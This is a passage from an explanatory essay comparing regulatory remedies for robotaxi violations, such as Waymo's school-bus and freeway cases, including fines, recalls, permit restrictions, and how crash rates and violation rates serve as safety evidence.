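A fine can also push a company towards the wrong fix. Moon (2026) reports in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* that the state will penalise companies whose robotaxis block first responders for more than 30 minutes. This penalty adds to the pressure to move cars too soon after a collision.

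### Which remedy reaches the cause

| Remedy | Speed | Evidence required | Effect on the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Depends on the local process | One violation | None, unless fixing the software is cheaper than paying |
| Notice of noncompliance | Response within 72 hours | One alleged violation that an officer saw | Tells the company and the DMV about the problem |
| Recall | New software 6 to 16 weeks after the first event in each recall's main series | A safety defect, usually shown by a pattern of events | Aims at the cause, but can miss part of it |
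| Permit restriction | Six days after the November violations | A finding that the operation is hazardous | Prevents the violation while the company looks for the cause |

The six-day figure makes the permit restriction look slightly faster than it was, because similar violations had occurred six months earlier. Waymo itself responded fastest, restricting freeway driving one day after the May incidents. It was less willing to restrict driving around schools. Austin's school district asked it to stop operating during school pickup and drop-off, and told Reuters that the company had refused, according to techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*.

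In the school-bus and centre-line cases, the companies installed the new software before they filed the recalls. The recalls still put the cause and the remedy on public record, which later allowed NHTSA to ask whether the school-bus remedy had worked.

The remedies also differ in when the company's duty ends. Waymo treated the remedy in its school-bus recall as complete once every affected car had the new software. California's freeway restriction lasts until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, adds that the company must prove its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency scenes. California's condition is better because a software update may not fix the problem.

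A regulator could apply the same condition to recalls by asking for the number of violations per encounter before and after the update. As in simulated testing, showing a failure rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 typical encounters without a failure. None of the published school-bus counts includes the number of encounters.

### Crash rates and rule-breaking

Companies argue that crashes matter more than infractions. Alongside the school-bus recall, Waymo said it had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars* reports that the company also claimed its November update had made its cars better than humans around school buses. Human drivers set a low standard, as five other vehicles passed the same bus in Austin on 12 January. If replacing human drivers prevents many injuries,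 taking robotaxis off the road over a rare violation could lead to more deaths than it prevents.

A lower crash rate is a strong argument for allowing robotaxis in a city, but a much weaker reason to tolerate a known fault, because the company can usually fix the fault and keep the lower crash rate. An average over all driving can also hide a rare danger. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week when NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation, and nearly all of those miles involved no stopped school bus.

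The absence of collisions is weak evidence of safety. If 24 cars pass a stopped bus and none hits a child, the chance of hitting one could still be as high as 12% per pass, at 95% confidence. The true figure is surely much lower, but 24 passes are too few to show it. Violations are more common than crashes, so they reveal a fault sooner. They also tend to repeat across a fleet, as when seven cars with the same software entered closed lanes on one day.

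A simple total of infractions can also mislead, because 8,309 parking tickets would outweigh 24 school-bus violations. Regulators should use crash rates to compare robotaxis with human drivers, and track the rate of each dangerous violation separately to decide whether a company has fixed it.
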